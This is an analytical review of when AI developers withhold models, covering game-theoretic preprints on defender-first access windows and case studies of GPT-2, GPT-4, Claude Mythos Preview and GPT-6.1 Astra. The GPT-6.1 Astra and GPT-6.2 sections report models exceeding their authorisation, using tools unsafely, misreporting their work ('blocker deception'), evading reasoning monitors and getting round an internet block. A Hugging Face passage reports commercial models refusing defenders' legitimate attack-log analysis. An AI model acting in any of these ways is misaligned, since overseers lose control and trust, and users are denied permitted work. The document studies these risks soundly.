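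In the full game, when both sides share the same model, attack frequency rises from 0.27 with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Mythos Preview. The defender's welfare barely changes, from −13.79 to −13.22. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the Lewis Carroll character who must keep running to stay in the same place. If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has Opus 4.6, attack frequency falls to 0.26 and the defender's welfare rises to −9.47. Landolt and colleagues conclude that the defender's welfare depends on the gap between the two sides rather than on the level they share.

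The defender's extra steps only partly explain the Red Queen result, which also depends on AI having improved more at attack than at defence. At GPT-4o's success rates, the defender would take about 35 weeks on average to ship a patch, while the attacker would take about 39 weeks to write an exploit. The attacker is faster only from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards. Between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, the estimated weekly chance of writing an exploit rises more than sixfold, from 0.04 to 0.26, while the chances of writing and of testing a patch each roughly triple.

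Landolt and colleagues tested the result on four successive model releases, with 150 random draws of the success rates for each. A defender-first window was the best choice in 80% to 95% of draws, most often for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. When attackers and defenders raced over two flaws, the best window for Mythos Preview was 24 rounds, or about 168 days, and it lowered attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27. With one flaw, the median best window was half as long, at 12 rounds or 84 days. Real software has far more than two flaws. Landolt and colleagues present the result as a strategy, not a precise duration.

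### Estimates from a panel of personas

The success rates in this game are estimates, not measurements. Landolt and colleagues got them from five personas run on the language model GPT-5.1: a defensive specialist, a malware reverse engineer, an AI security researcher, a threat-intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona received benchmark results and the models' system cards and estimated the chance of completing each step in a week.

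The method comes from *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026). In the original Delphi method, human experts estimate a quantity, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Lorenz and Fritz had personas do the same. On questions with known answers, the personas' estimates correlated with the truth at 0.91 to 0.98, and they agreed with panels of human experts on most quantities. This is good evidence that personas can extract information from benchmarks, but it does not confirm that an attacker with Mythos Preview has a 26% chance of writing an exploit in a given week, because there is no known answer to check against. The range of 80% to 95% reflects only the spread of the five personas' answers, and it probably understates the uncertainty because they all ran on the same model and may share its mistakes.

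The draws were also unlikely to favor a public release over a window. Keeping the new model from the attacker cannot hurt the defender in this game, so the only reason to shorten the window is the assumed cost of delay. A public release is better only when the gap between the two models is too small to outweigh that cost. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on the cost, so they picked a value that made an intermediate window best in a trial run with invented success rates. However, they report that some window remained best for Mythos Preview at every cost they examined.

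Two other simplifications affect the size of the benefit. The defender in the game can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which real defenders cannot do. The attacker cares only about doing damage and ignores the cost of attacking, which exaggerates the harm.

### Who finds a substitute first

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) starts from the worry that attackers may be better than defenders at getting round a restriction. An intelligence agency or a criminal gang might steal a model's weights, distil a hosted version, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign rival's model, while a small hospital often has none of these options.

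The calculation includes skilled attackers, opportunistic attackers who misuse whatever is easy to get, and a scattered population of defenders. While a model is restricted, skilled attackers find an adequate substitute at a rate λS and defenders find one at a rate λD. The chance of finding a substitute in the next week is the same however long the search has lasted, so the average wait is one divided by the rate. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for skilled attackers, an average wait of about 12.6 months, and 0.70 a year for defenders, about 17 months.

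Commey then adds up the time each group has the capability, giving less weight to time further in the future. If the weight declines at rate ρ, the total for a group with rate λ is λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)). This total rises with λ, so restriction gives skilled attackers more discounted access time than defenders exactly when λS exceeds λD. With the illustrative rates and ρ = 0.35, skilled attackers have the capability for 73% of discounted future time under restriction, and defenders have it for 67%. Both would have it for 100% if the model were open from the start.

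This result concerns access and does not show that release is better, because one attacker might do more damage with a model than many defenders could prevent. Release can also add more capability to attackers than to defenders. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes slowly (λS = 0.2) and defenders find them quickly (λD = 1.5). After a year, release has added about 3.7 times as much capability to the attackers as to the defenders.

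The strongest case for restricting a model is that it holds back opportunists. At the illustrative rates, 39% of skilled attackers and 50% of defenders would still lack a substitute after a year, and so would gain from an immediate release. Nearly all opportunists would gain, because they hardly search for substitutes. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who can use a piece of research but could not have discovered it themselves, and who therefore benefit most from its publication. When a tool is very easy to use, that zone includes people with little skill.

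Defenders who have access to a model cannot always use it for their work. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, its security team tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker events. The models refused because the material contained real attack commands, so the team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open model that it ran on its own machines. Commey notes that one incident cannot show how often safeguards obstruct defenders this way.

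### When release overtakes control

Commey next asks how the choice changes as skilled attackers find substitutes faster, with everything else held fixed. As their speed increases, broad release looks better relative to controlled access, because control prevents less. If control is better when attackers can never find a substitute, and release is better when they find one immediately, then the ranking switches at exactly one speed.

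That threshold may not exist. If opportunists would do enough damage, control is better no matter how fast skilled attackers are. If wide access brings large enough benefits, release can be better even when skilled attackers are slow. And if a hostile state already has an equivalent model, restriction doesn't hold that state back and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. Control is then justified only if it prevents misuse by other people or losses that nobody can reverse.

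Commey compares four policies: controlled access, early access for defenders followed by open weights with safeguards, immediate open weights with safeguards, and immediate open weights with few restrictions. Controlled access includes a hosted service that the developer monitors, so the comparison is little help to a company choosing between selling access to a model and keeping it entirely to itself.

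To see how the ranking varies, Commey calculated welfare for 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Immediate open weights with safeguards were best in 43.6% of combinations, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. Commey warns that these shares are not probabilities. They depend on the range of values chosen for each input. Controlled access was best in only 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges but in 32.3% with wider ones, nearly as many as safeguarded open weights (33.4%).

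How these shares change is more informative than the shares themselves. The share for controlled access rises from 2.5% in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse to 38.2% in the highest. It falls only from 25.3% in the slowest quarter for attackers' substitution to 12.9% in the fastest. The assumed benefits of wide access also have a larger effect than substitution speed, so a company could know exactly how quickly attackers find substitutes and still not know whether to release.

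At the illustrative values, the best policy is a window of 1.72 years, with a welfare of −1.067. Immediate safeguarded release is close behind at −1.112, and controlled access scores −1.459. Commey allowed windows of up to two years and advises against treating 1.72 as a recommendation. The result also depends on the discount rate of ρ = 0.35, at which a harm two years away counts for about half as much as one today. Delaying publication by 1.72 years therefore cuts the weight of any permanent loss from open weights by about 45%, even if nobody uses the time to prepare. Someone who cares equally about harm in every year would not count that reduction as a benefit. Commey did not vary the rate.

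### The chance of a head start

A defender-first window gives defenders an exclusive head start only if they put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the window closes. Let μ be the yearly rate at which the selected defenders deploy protection, and let τ be the length of the window in years. Commey shows that the probability of a head start is:

**P = μ / (μ + λS) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λS)τ))**

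The fraction is the chance that a defender would beat the attackers if the window never closed. The rest of the formula is the chance that at least one defender or attacker finishes before the window closes.

For example, at Commey's illustrative deployment rate of μ = 2.5, defenders need just under five months on average. A six-month window gives τ = 0.5. With λS = 0.95, the fraction is 2.5 / 3.45, or about 0.72. The exponent is −3.45 × 0.5 = −1.725, so the second factor is about 0.82. Their product is a probability of about 60%. The table repeats the calculation for faster attackers, for a longer window and for faster defenders.

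| Attackers' average time to find a substitute | Six-month window | Twelve-month window | Six-month window, defenders twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (λS = 0) | 71% | 92% | 92% |
| 12.6 months (λS = 0.95) | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| 4 months (λS = 3) | 43% | 45% | 61% |
| 2 months (λS = 6) | 29% | 29% | 45% |

If attackers never find a substitute, doubling the window helps exactly as much as doubling the defenders' speed. If they need only four months to find one, even an endless window would raise the chance from 43% to at most 45%, while doubling the defenders' speed would raise it to 61%. A company worried about quick substitution would therefore do better to pay for testing and installing patches than to hold the model back for another six months.

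Four months is plausible because the UK's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models trailed comparable closed ones on cyber tasks by four to seven months. Commey cautions that this lag between release dates is not the same as the time an attacker needs to obtain and use a substitute.

The formula describes one typical deployment. It treats any late finish as a failure, even though a hospital that installs a patch a week after attackers find a substitute is still safer from then on. The formula also leaves out faulty patches and leaks from the selected defenders, both of which would make the window less valuable.

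The deployment rate may not stay constant either. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, a 2026 paper, models flaws awaiting repair as a queue. If AI finds flaws faster than staff can fix them, the queue grows, staff get worse at picking out the urgent cases, and attackers have longer to exploit the unrepaired flaws. A model that is excellent at finding flaws but little help in repairing them could reduce μ just when defenders need it to be larger.

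Defenders might also be fast enough to make attackers give up. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), the attacker chooses how much effort to put into looking for a flaw. The attacker stops searching, because it is no longer worthwhile, once the rate at which defenders find flaws multiplied by the rate at which they repair them reaches a threshold. Below the threshold, the chance of a successful attack is one minus the square root of the ratio of this product to the threshold. If the product is a quarter of the threshold, that chance is 50%, and doubling both rates brings it to zero. Defenders who could reach the threshold with publicly available tools would not need a window. As defenders approach the threshold, however, attackers may at first search harder to keep up.

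Such windows suit software much better than biology. Suppose protection against a pathogen takes five years on average (μ = 0.2). A six-month window then gives less than a 10% chance of a head start, even if attackers never find a substitute. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that HIV has no vaccine after decades of work. If no defence is coming, withholding has to keep the capability from attackers for as long as the danger lasts.

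### The assumption that divides the two models

Landolt and colleagues assume the attacker stays one generation behind for the whole window, while Commey assumes the attacker can find a substitute on any day. The top row of the head-start table, where λS is zero, matches the assumption in *The Oracle's Gambit*. The rows below it show how much of the benefit remains when the attacker can find substitutes.

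The same point applies to the planned 168-day window for Mythos Preview. If attackers take 12.6 months on average to find a substitute, the window lasts an average of 136 days, ending when they find one or when the model is publicly released, whichever comes first. It lasts an average of 91 days if they take four months on average, and 57 days if they take two. The developer would still bear the burden of up to 168 days of delay.

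Landolt and colleagues assume that an attacker can't obtain a comparable model from anyone but the developer. This fits poorly with their own starting point, which is that the old system of disclosure is failing because AI lets many attackers easily rediscover the same flaw. They leave competition between developers to future work.

Commey's assumptions are more favorable to the window than those of *The Oracle's Gambit* in two respects. The attacker in *The Oracle's Gambit* keeps using the older model and can win the race with it, or can work out the flaw from a shipped patch. In Commey's calculation, skilled attackers gain nothing until they have a substitute, and they learn nothing from the defenders' patches. Adding those two routes would further reduce the window's value. But Commey also ignores any substitutes that defenders outside the selected group find during the window, which makes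 the window look somewhat worse than it is.

The two papers also disagree about whether a company's own interests would lead it to delay release for too short or too long a time. Landolt and colleagues expect a company to choose too short a window, because it loses sales while other people get the protection. Commey points out that controlled access can be profitable because it keeps customers dependent on the developer, so a company might restrict a model for longer than society would want. Both pressures are plausible. A company that earns nothing from a model until its public release has a reason to shorten the delay, while one that charges selected customers for early access may have a reason to extend it.

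Part of the disagreement over substitutes concerns who is making the decision. Commey's λS includes models released by competitors, and a company acting alone has to take those releases as given. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore the likelihood that someone else will publish and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If every leading developer held back models of a certain strength, λS would fall and each developer's window would be more useful. So each company might be right that its own window is nearly useless, even though a shared one would work. Measuring a model's marginal risk against a competitor's model has the same problem.

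### Risks that neither model covers

Both papers begin after the developer has trained the model and mainly consider attacks by outsiders. Landolt and colleagues state that the developer does not directly cause harm. Their embargo also differs from how companies usually withhold models, because neither player has the new model and the developer does nothing with it.

Commey comes a little closer to the risks inside a company by including possible harm from controlled systems, such as through a breach at the provider or political capture. This harm is set to zero in the illustrative case. Controlled access is best in 25.8% of combinations when the harm is in the lowest quarter of its range, but in only 12.7% when it is in the highest quarter. Neither paper models an AI system that escapes from its developer or sabotages the training of its successor.

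Both papers help to estimate *c*, what withholding removes, for misuse by outsiders. They also cover one part of *g*, what withholding adds, by counting the protection that defenders lose while they wait. They do not estimate *s*, the share of risk that depends on release. A reader who thinks that most of the danger comes from loss of control could accept both papers' equations and still not know whether withholding lowers total risk.

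Racing is also missing, though other economists have modelled it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a company's internal capabilities become visible to others, and start to produce profit and risk, only after a lag. The lag allows for a gap between internal and public capabilities, but the paper assumes that a model is harmless until the company deploys it, which METR rejects.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a related model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. They race indefinitely when the risk is low and do not race when it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. If that is right, a company that secretly withholds a strong model may weaken any understanding with its rivals about going slowly, and this drawback belongs in *g*. Publishing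 the model's test results could reduce the secrecy, but would also show rivals how far behind they were.

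## Cases in which a developer held a model back

The preprints rely on guesses for numbers that real decisions might supply. Four such decisions are on record: OpenAI delayed GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. It is much easier to say what followed each decision than what it caused, because nobody saw what would have happened if the company had chosen otherwise.

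### GPT-2: nine months in four steps

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, few other programs could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI published only the smallest of its four versions that month, with 124 million weights. Versions with 355 million and 774 million weights followed in May and August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, came out in November, nine months after the announcement. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI worked during the delay with research groups at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. The groups received a model under a non-commercial agreement or used the larger ones through a secure interface.

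OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to generate fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media. It planned to study each version of the model before publishing a larger one. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the plan as an attempt to buy time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society get used to large language models.

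OpenAI found very little misuse of GPT-2. It monitored public forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns, and found talk of misusing the model but no clear sharing of malicious code and only a few explicit plans. Most of the people involved understood little about machine learning, and the talk had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the talk to press coverage of the original announcement, so by declaring the model too dangerous to publish, OpenAI may have created some of the interest it then measured. They also acknowledge that they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminal groups were doing.

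Two outside researchers at Cornell had GPT-2 continue a real *New York Times* story and asked people whether the result was credible. Readers found hand-picked samples from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger versions, the figure was about 75%, statistically similar to the genuine articles. A second study, which did not hand-pick samples, found that the last increase in size made less difference than the one before it. On this measure, in August a propagandist could already get most of what GPT-2 offered, and the final three months of withholding held back only a small further improvement.

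Detection improved somewhat during the delay. In May, OpenAI published a simple program to distinguish GPT-2's writing from human writing. At GPT-2's default setting, the program was right 88% of the time for the smallest version but only 74% for the largest, where guessing would give 50%. By November, OpenAI had a detector that was about 95% accurate on the full model, and it published the code, knowing that this would also help people evade it. However, anyone with the weights can retrain the model. The Middlebury group trained GPT-2 on extremist writing, and the model produced text that matched the ideology. A detector built by another laboratory was much worse at recognising this text than the original model's output.

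Meanwhile, outsiders were copying the model. A student at the Technical University of Munich replicated GPT-2 and planned to publish his copy, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that they could. OpenAI concluded that keeping the full version secret was no longer a sound strategy, because it had already described the model and motivated people could rebuild it. Within months, the fraction of release-dependent risk that withholding removes (*c* in the earlier formula) was shrinking.

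Some other developers became more cautious. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington released GROVER, a model that writes and detects fake news, in stages. Hugging Face kept some of its internal language models private, and Salesforce published an analysis of the social effects of such models alongside its own model. GROVER's creators, however, found that their largest model could detect its own output and that of its smaller versions 92% of the time, and argued that researchers should release large generators so that defenders could use them. OpenAI replied that a release also makes misuse possible, and that defences sometimes fail.

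The lack of visible misuse has at least three possible explanations. The delay may have prevented misuse, GPT-2 may not have been capable enough to be worth misusing, or misuse may have gone undetected. OpenAI's own analysis found that producing convincing messages in bulk still took a lot of human supervision, which supports the second explanation, at least for less skilled people. Judging the delay's effect would require comparing GPT-2 with a similar model released all at once. OpenAI's report also came out with the full model, so it could not cover what happened after that release.

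A staged release can also end before the developer intends. Stability AI began offering its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service in 2022, planning to publish the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), someone leaked them after 12 days.

### GPT-4: seven months of testing

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it to the public about seven months later, on 14 March 2023. In the meantime, it gave early versions to outside testers and to Microsoft. On 7 February, five weeks before the public release, Microsoft began admitting people to a preview of its new Bing search engine, whose chatbot ran on an early, less finished version of GPT-4. The chatbot's replies included threats to some users and a declaration of love to a journalist, and Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations. Microsoft confirmed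 on 14 March that the chatbot had been using GPT-4.

OpenAI wanted the time for testing and safety training. More than 50 outside experts in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk tried to make the model misbehave. A team at the Alignment Research Center, which later became METR, tested whether early versions could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help. It found them ineffective at both. The team did not have the final version and could not retrain the model for the task.

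OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), the safety document that accompanied the release, prints answers from before and after this work, showing that the early version helped with dangerous requests that the released version refused. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for disallowed content. This figure compares GPT-4 with an older model rather than with GPT-4 as it stood in August, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the extra months.

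The card also discusses racing, which OpenAI called acceleration risk. OpenAI asked expert forecasters how changes to the launch would affect concrete signs of acceleration. They predicted that delaying the launch a further six months would reduce acceleration, as would announcing the model more quietly than GPT-3. OpenAI released the model without the further delay.

This is rare evidence that a release can add to total risk by speeding up rivals, in which case withholding would lower the risk. But the card gives only the direction of the effect, not its size. The forecast would fit a rival's schedule shortening by one week or by five months, and OpenAI described its methods as experimental. OpenAI also acknowledged that a quiet announcement may achieve little when a product gives people a new ability they can easily try.

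On 30 November 2022, while OpenAI was still withholding GPT-4, it released ChatGPT, which ran on the older GPT-3.5 and soon drew a very large audience. If ChatGPT set off most of the competition that followed, that competition was already under way, and withholding GPT-4 for another six months might have slowed it only a little. Testing this would require a world in which OpenAI released GPT-4 in September 2023 and its rivals' plans were otherwise the same.

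### Claude Mythos Preview: access for selected defenders

Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, after the 24-hour review described earlier, and announced it six weeks later, on 7 April. Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did not plan to make the model generally available. It instead gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks before the announcement, so the period of purely internal use was shorter than six weeks. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, according to its page on *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a successor. The total is therefore roughly 200 organisations.

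Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start because it judged that AI could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. In the announcement, it also predicted that securing the world's software might take years, while AI capabilities would advance substantially within months, which is a reason to doubt the plan. The software developer Simon Willison nevertheless supported the decision on the day of the announcement, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

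The model found flaws quickly. By the announcement Anthropic had used it to identify thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and the company described three that the software's maintainers had since repaired:

- a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine by connecting to it;
- a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without noticing the problem;
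- several flaws in the core of Linux that the model combined, without human guidance, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

Repairs came much more slowly. Anthropic's security researchers wrote on 7 April that more than 99% of the flaws they had found were still unpatched. For many of these, the company published only a cryptographic fingerprint, which kept the flaw secret but would let the company prove later that it had known about it. Mozilla did better, fixing 271 flaws that the model had found in its Firefox browser.

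Mozilla has its own engineers, and Firefox can update itself on most users' computers. Volunteers who maintain a small open-source library have neither advantage. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The credits can pay for finding flaws and writing patches, but someone still has to check each patch and persuade users to install it. Flaws can therefore pile up in the queue that *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* describes.

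In April, Anthropic said it was investigating a report that unauthorised users had reached the model through one of its outside suppliers. Each additional partner makes such a leak a little more likely, but limiting access to very few partners protects less software.

Nobody knows how many attacks the restriction prevented. Estimating that would require knowing which flaws attackers would have found with Mythos Preview, which they found anyway with older models, and how many systems the partners repaired in time. The number of flaws found is not a measure of attacks prevented, because defenders could also have found them, and probably more, after a public release. Rival developers later had models of similar ability, so the benefit also depends on how much the partners had repaired by then.

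The existing evidence comes mostly from Anthropic and organisations it chose. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* anticipated this problem in 2021. It proposed that a neutral "staged release board" should pick outside testers, because testers who publish unflattering results may worry about losing their early access. Anthropic similarly suggested that an independent body might be best placed to run such work in the medium term, and six months later Anthropic was still running the programme itself.

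### Fable 5: a public version with parts switched off

Anthropic had said from the beginning that it wanted people to be able to use models of this class safely. On 9 June 2026, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview and fifteen weeks after first using it internally, the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Its restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, went to a small group of vetted partners. Fable models have safeguards that block or limit their performance in risky areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Mythos models give approved organisations more capability in these areas.

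For the public, the defender-first window lasted nine weeks by one measure, compared with the 24 weeks that *The Oracle's Gambit* calculated for Mythos Preview. By another measure it never closed, because the public still could not use the full cyber abilities. The right measure depends on how well the safeguards work.

Anthropic soon suspended Fable 5 for about 18 days, and it apologised to customers on its Mythos page for the loss of Mythos 5. US export controls applied to Mythos 5, and after lifting them the government approved renewed access for a set of American organisations. Unlike in the other cases, a government was restricting a model that the developer wanted to supply. The restriction also took the model away from defenders who had been using it. The suspension of Fable 5 might serve as a small natural experiment, because the public had the model, lost it and got it back.

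By the 5.2 generation, released in the autumn, Anthropic states outright that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. For researchers doing scientific programming, Fable is only slightly less useful than Mythos. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3% on a benchmark of this work and Fable 5.2 scores 74.6%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks in which the safeguards intervene.

But the restrictions on the public version are only as strong as its filters. In the same results, Claude Opus 5.5, a generally available model, scored 67.6% on a set of simulated cyberattacks with its safeguards off, while Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic still reserved for vetted organisations, scored 61.7%. Someone who found a reliable way round the safeguards on Opus 5.5 would therefore have had a model that performed better on this test than the restricted one. Anthropic had withheld a model in April,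 but by October it was restricting how people could use models that were available to anyone. On 6 October it reorganised access accordingly. Security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access, with weaker filters on several models, and the members of Project Glasswing moved to one of those levels.

Releasing a model widely with filters has advantages over limiting it to selected organisations. The developer can monitor requests as they arrive, and Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to do this. The developer can also loosen the filters for a hospital's security team without loosening them for everyone. The disadvantage is that a fault in the filters gives millions of users access to the blocked capabilities at once, whereas a model limited to 200 organisations can leak only through them or the developer.

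### GPT-6.1 Astra: a model that overstepped

OpenAI had planned to bring GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and to Codex, its coding tool, in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it would not. It never released the model to any customer, though it kept using the base model, the version before the final stages of training, for research and to train other models.

OpenAI paused the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's conduct in tests. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued a project without asking for permission and used outside tools when this was unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had and had not done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" in staying within its authorisation and in reporting its work. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*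 (2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the newspaper could not say which.

These faults were connected to OpenAI's effort to make the model less "lazy", or less likely to give up when a task became hard. A persistent agent finishes more work, but it is also more likely to get past obstacles that somebody put there on purpose. Jain called this a trade-off and said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). A model can therefore miss the bar for release and still be good enough for internal use.

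Days earlier, OpenAI had stopped all training, testing and other work in which its most capable models used tools, after an agent in training got round a block on internet access on 20 September. The agent was a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra, and the pause addressed what models might do inside OpenAI rather than what a released model might do for customers. By mid-November OpenAI had resumed training with internet access cut off, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

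Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a smaller model in the same family, to paying ChatGPT users and developers. It did so although Terra had reached the higher of the company's two danger levels for cybersecurity. At that level a model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's rules require safeguards while such a model is being developed, whether or not it will be released, and Terra kept the protections built for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said that Terra was more likely than the previous Terra to stay within its task and to be honest about what had blocked it. In the same month, the company withheld a related model whose conduct, unlike Terra's, was not acceptable.

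GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, 50 days after OpenAI cancelled the release of its predecessor. OpenAI had planned that release for October, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for an improved Astra. It is less clear whether the new model was better behaved. The commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety document as rating it similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this fault, which it calls "blocker deception". The new model was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning in some tests, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

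The quoted comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, which customers already had, not with GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved. GPT-6.2 may therefore be a large improvement on GPT-6.1 or a small one. OpenAI could settle this by publishing a direct comparison on the same tests. It would be harder to establish how much harm GPT-6.1 Astra would have done if released. Its faults appeared in tests, and most of its unauthorised steps might have been trivial, such as editing a file that the user hadn't mentioned, but with many users even a small share of serious ones would add up.

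### Misuse and misconduct

| Model | Main reason for withholding | How long the public waited | Risk that withholding could reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Misuse | Nine months from announcement to full model | Misuse |
| GPT-4 | Time for testing and safety training, with racing a further concern | About seven months from the end of training | Misuse and faster racing |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Misuse, mainly cyberattacks | Fifteen weeks from first internal use to Fable 5, which has safeguards | Misuse |
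| GPT-6.1 Astra | The model's own conduct | Never released; a successor came after 50 days | Loss of control, in a mild form, in customers' systems |

The last entry fits only loosely under loss of control, which is defined as harm that developers cannot correct. A coding agent that exceeds its instructions can usually be corrected, because the customer can stop it and OpenAI can withdraw the model. But it is the same kind of fault, and an agent with access to a company's servers could do something irreversible before anyone noticed.

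Substitutes affect the two kinds of withholding differently. Criminals who cannot get Mythos Preview will look for its dangerous ability elsewhere, so each rival model makes Anthropic's restriction less effective. Customers who cannot get GPT-6.1 Astra don't want an agent that exceeds its authority, and they will probably keep using GPT-6 Astra, which did better on the two evaluations, or buy from a competitor. Withholding a badly behaved model therefore remains useful even when equally capable models are on sale, provided that they behave better. If the competitor's agent behaves worse, some of the risk moves to another supplier.

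The companies also used the delays differently. OpenAI released the same GPT-2 in November that it had announced in February, and relied on others to prepare. With GPT-4 and the Astra models, the company used the delay to change what it would release. Anthropic did both by asking defenders to repair their software while it built safeguards for a public version. Changing the model can help even if outsiders do nothing, but it does not fix existing flaws in other people's software.

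None of the four decisions did much to reduce risk inside the company. OpenAI's staff could use GPT-4 throughout the seven months it was held back. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for weeks before the announcement, and OpenAI kept using the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra after dropping the release. If that base model contributes to a successor, its contribution will still reach the public, after whatever correction OpenAI manages to make.

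The effect on racing is uncertain except in the GPT-4 case, where forecasters at least predicted its direction. Restricting Mythos Preview kept most competitors from using it, but Google and Microsoft, which develop their own models, were among the first partners, and everyone else learned from the announcement what was possible. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra delayed OpenAI by some weeks while Anthropic was selling a rival model. A company that accepts such a delay might make it easier for others to do the same, or it might equally give them time to catch up.

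The Mythos restriction probably made concentration of power worse for a while. It gave an unusually strong tool to Anthropic and some of the world's largest companies, though for the stated purpose of protecting software that everyone uses. The later verification programme gave smaller security teams a way to get access, though Anthropic still decides who qualifies. By then the price had fallen from $25 to $8 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to the model.

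## How soon others match a withheld model

Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview could delay an attacker only until they got the same abilities another way. They might use a rival company's product, a model with open weights, a copy distilled from the original's answers, or the original itself, stolen. Commey treats these routes as independent and adds their rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker would wait six months on average for a suitable rival model, a year for a distilled copy and ten years for a successful theft. The yearly rates are then 2, 1 and 0.1, for a total of 3.1, so the average wait for whichever comes first is 12 ÷ 3.1, or about 3.9 months. Withholding the model so that nobody can distil it would lengthen the wait to 5.7 months. Making theft impossible while still selling access would lengthen it only to 4.0 months.

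The fastest route matters most, and for Mythos Preview that was probably a rival's model.

### Rival closed models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

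OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that GPT-5.5 also finished 3 of 10 attempts. On these figures, Anthropic's lead on this test lasted about two weeks.

However, AISI had by then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10. It also finished 3 of 10 on Cooling Tower, a second simulated attack that no model had completed before. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, distinguishes an early internal version from the stronger one that Anthropic gave its partners in April (*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). GPT-5.5 was very close to the early version.

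Ten attempts per model is a small sample. If GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos Preview were equally good and had nine successes between them, Mythos Preview would still get at least six of the nine about 18% of the time. Epoch AI's comparison draws on more evidence, combining about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. On that index, the partners' version was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% range 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months), so the ranges overlap. Epoch AI thinks many people saw no difference between the models because the first benchmarks were so easy that both scored close to the maximum.

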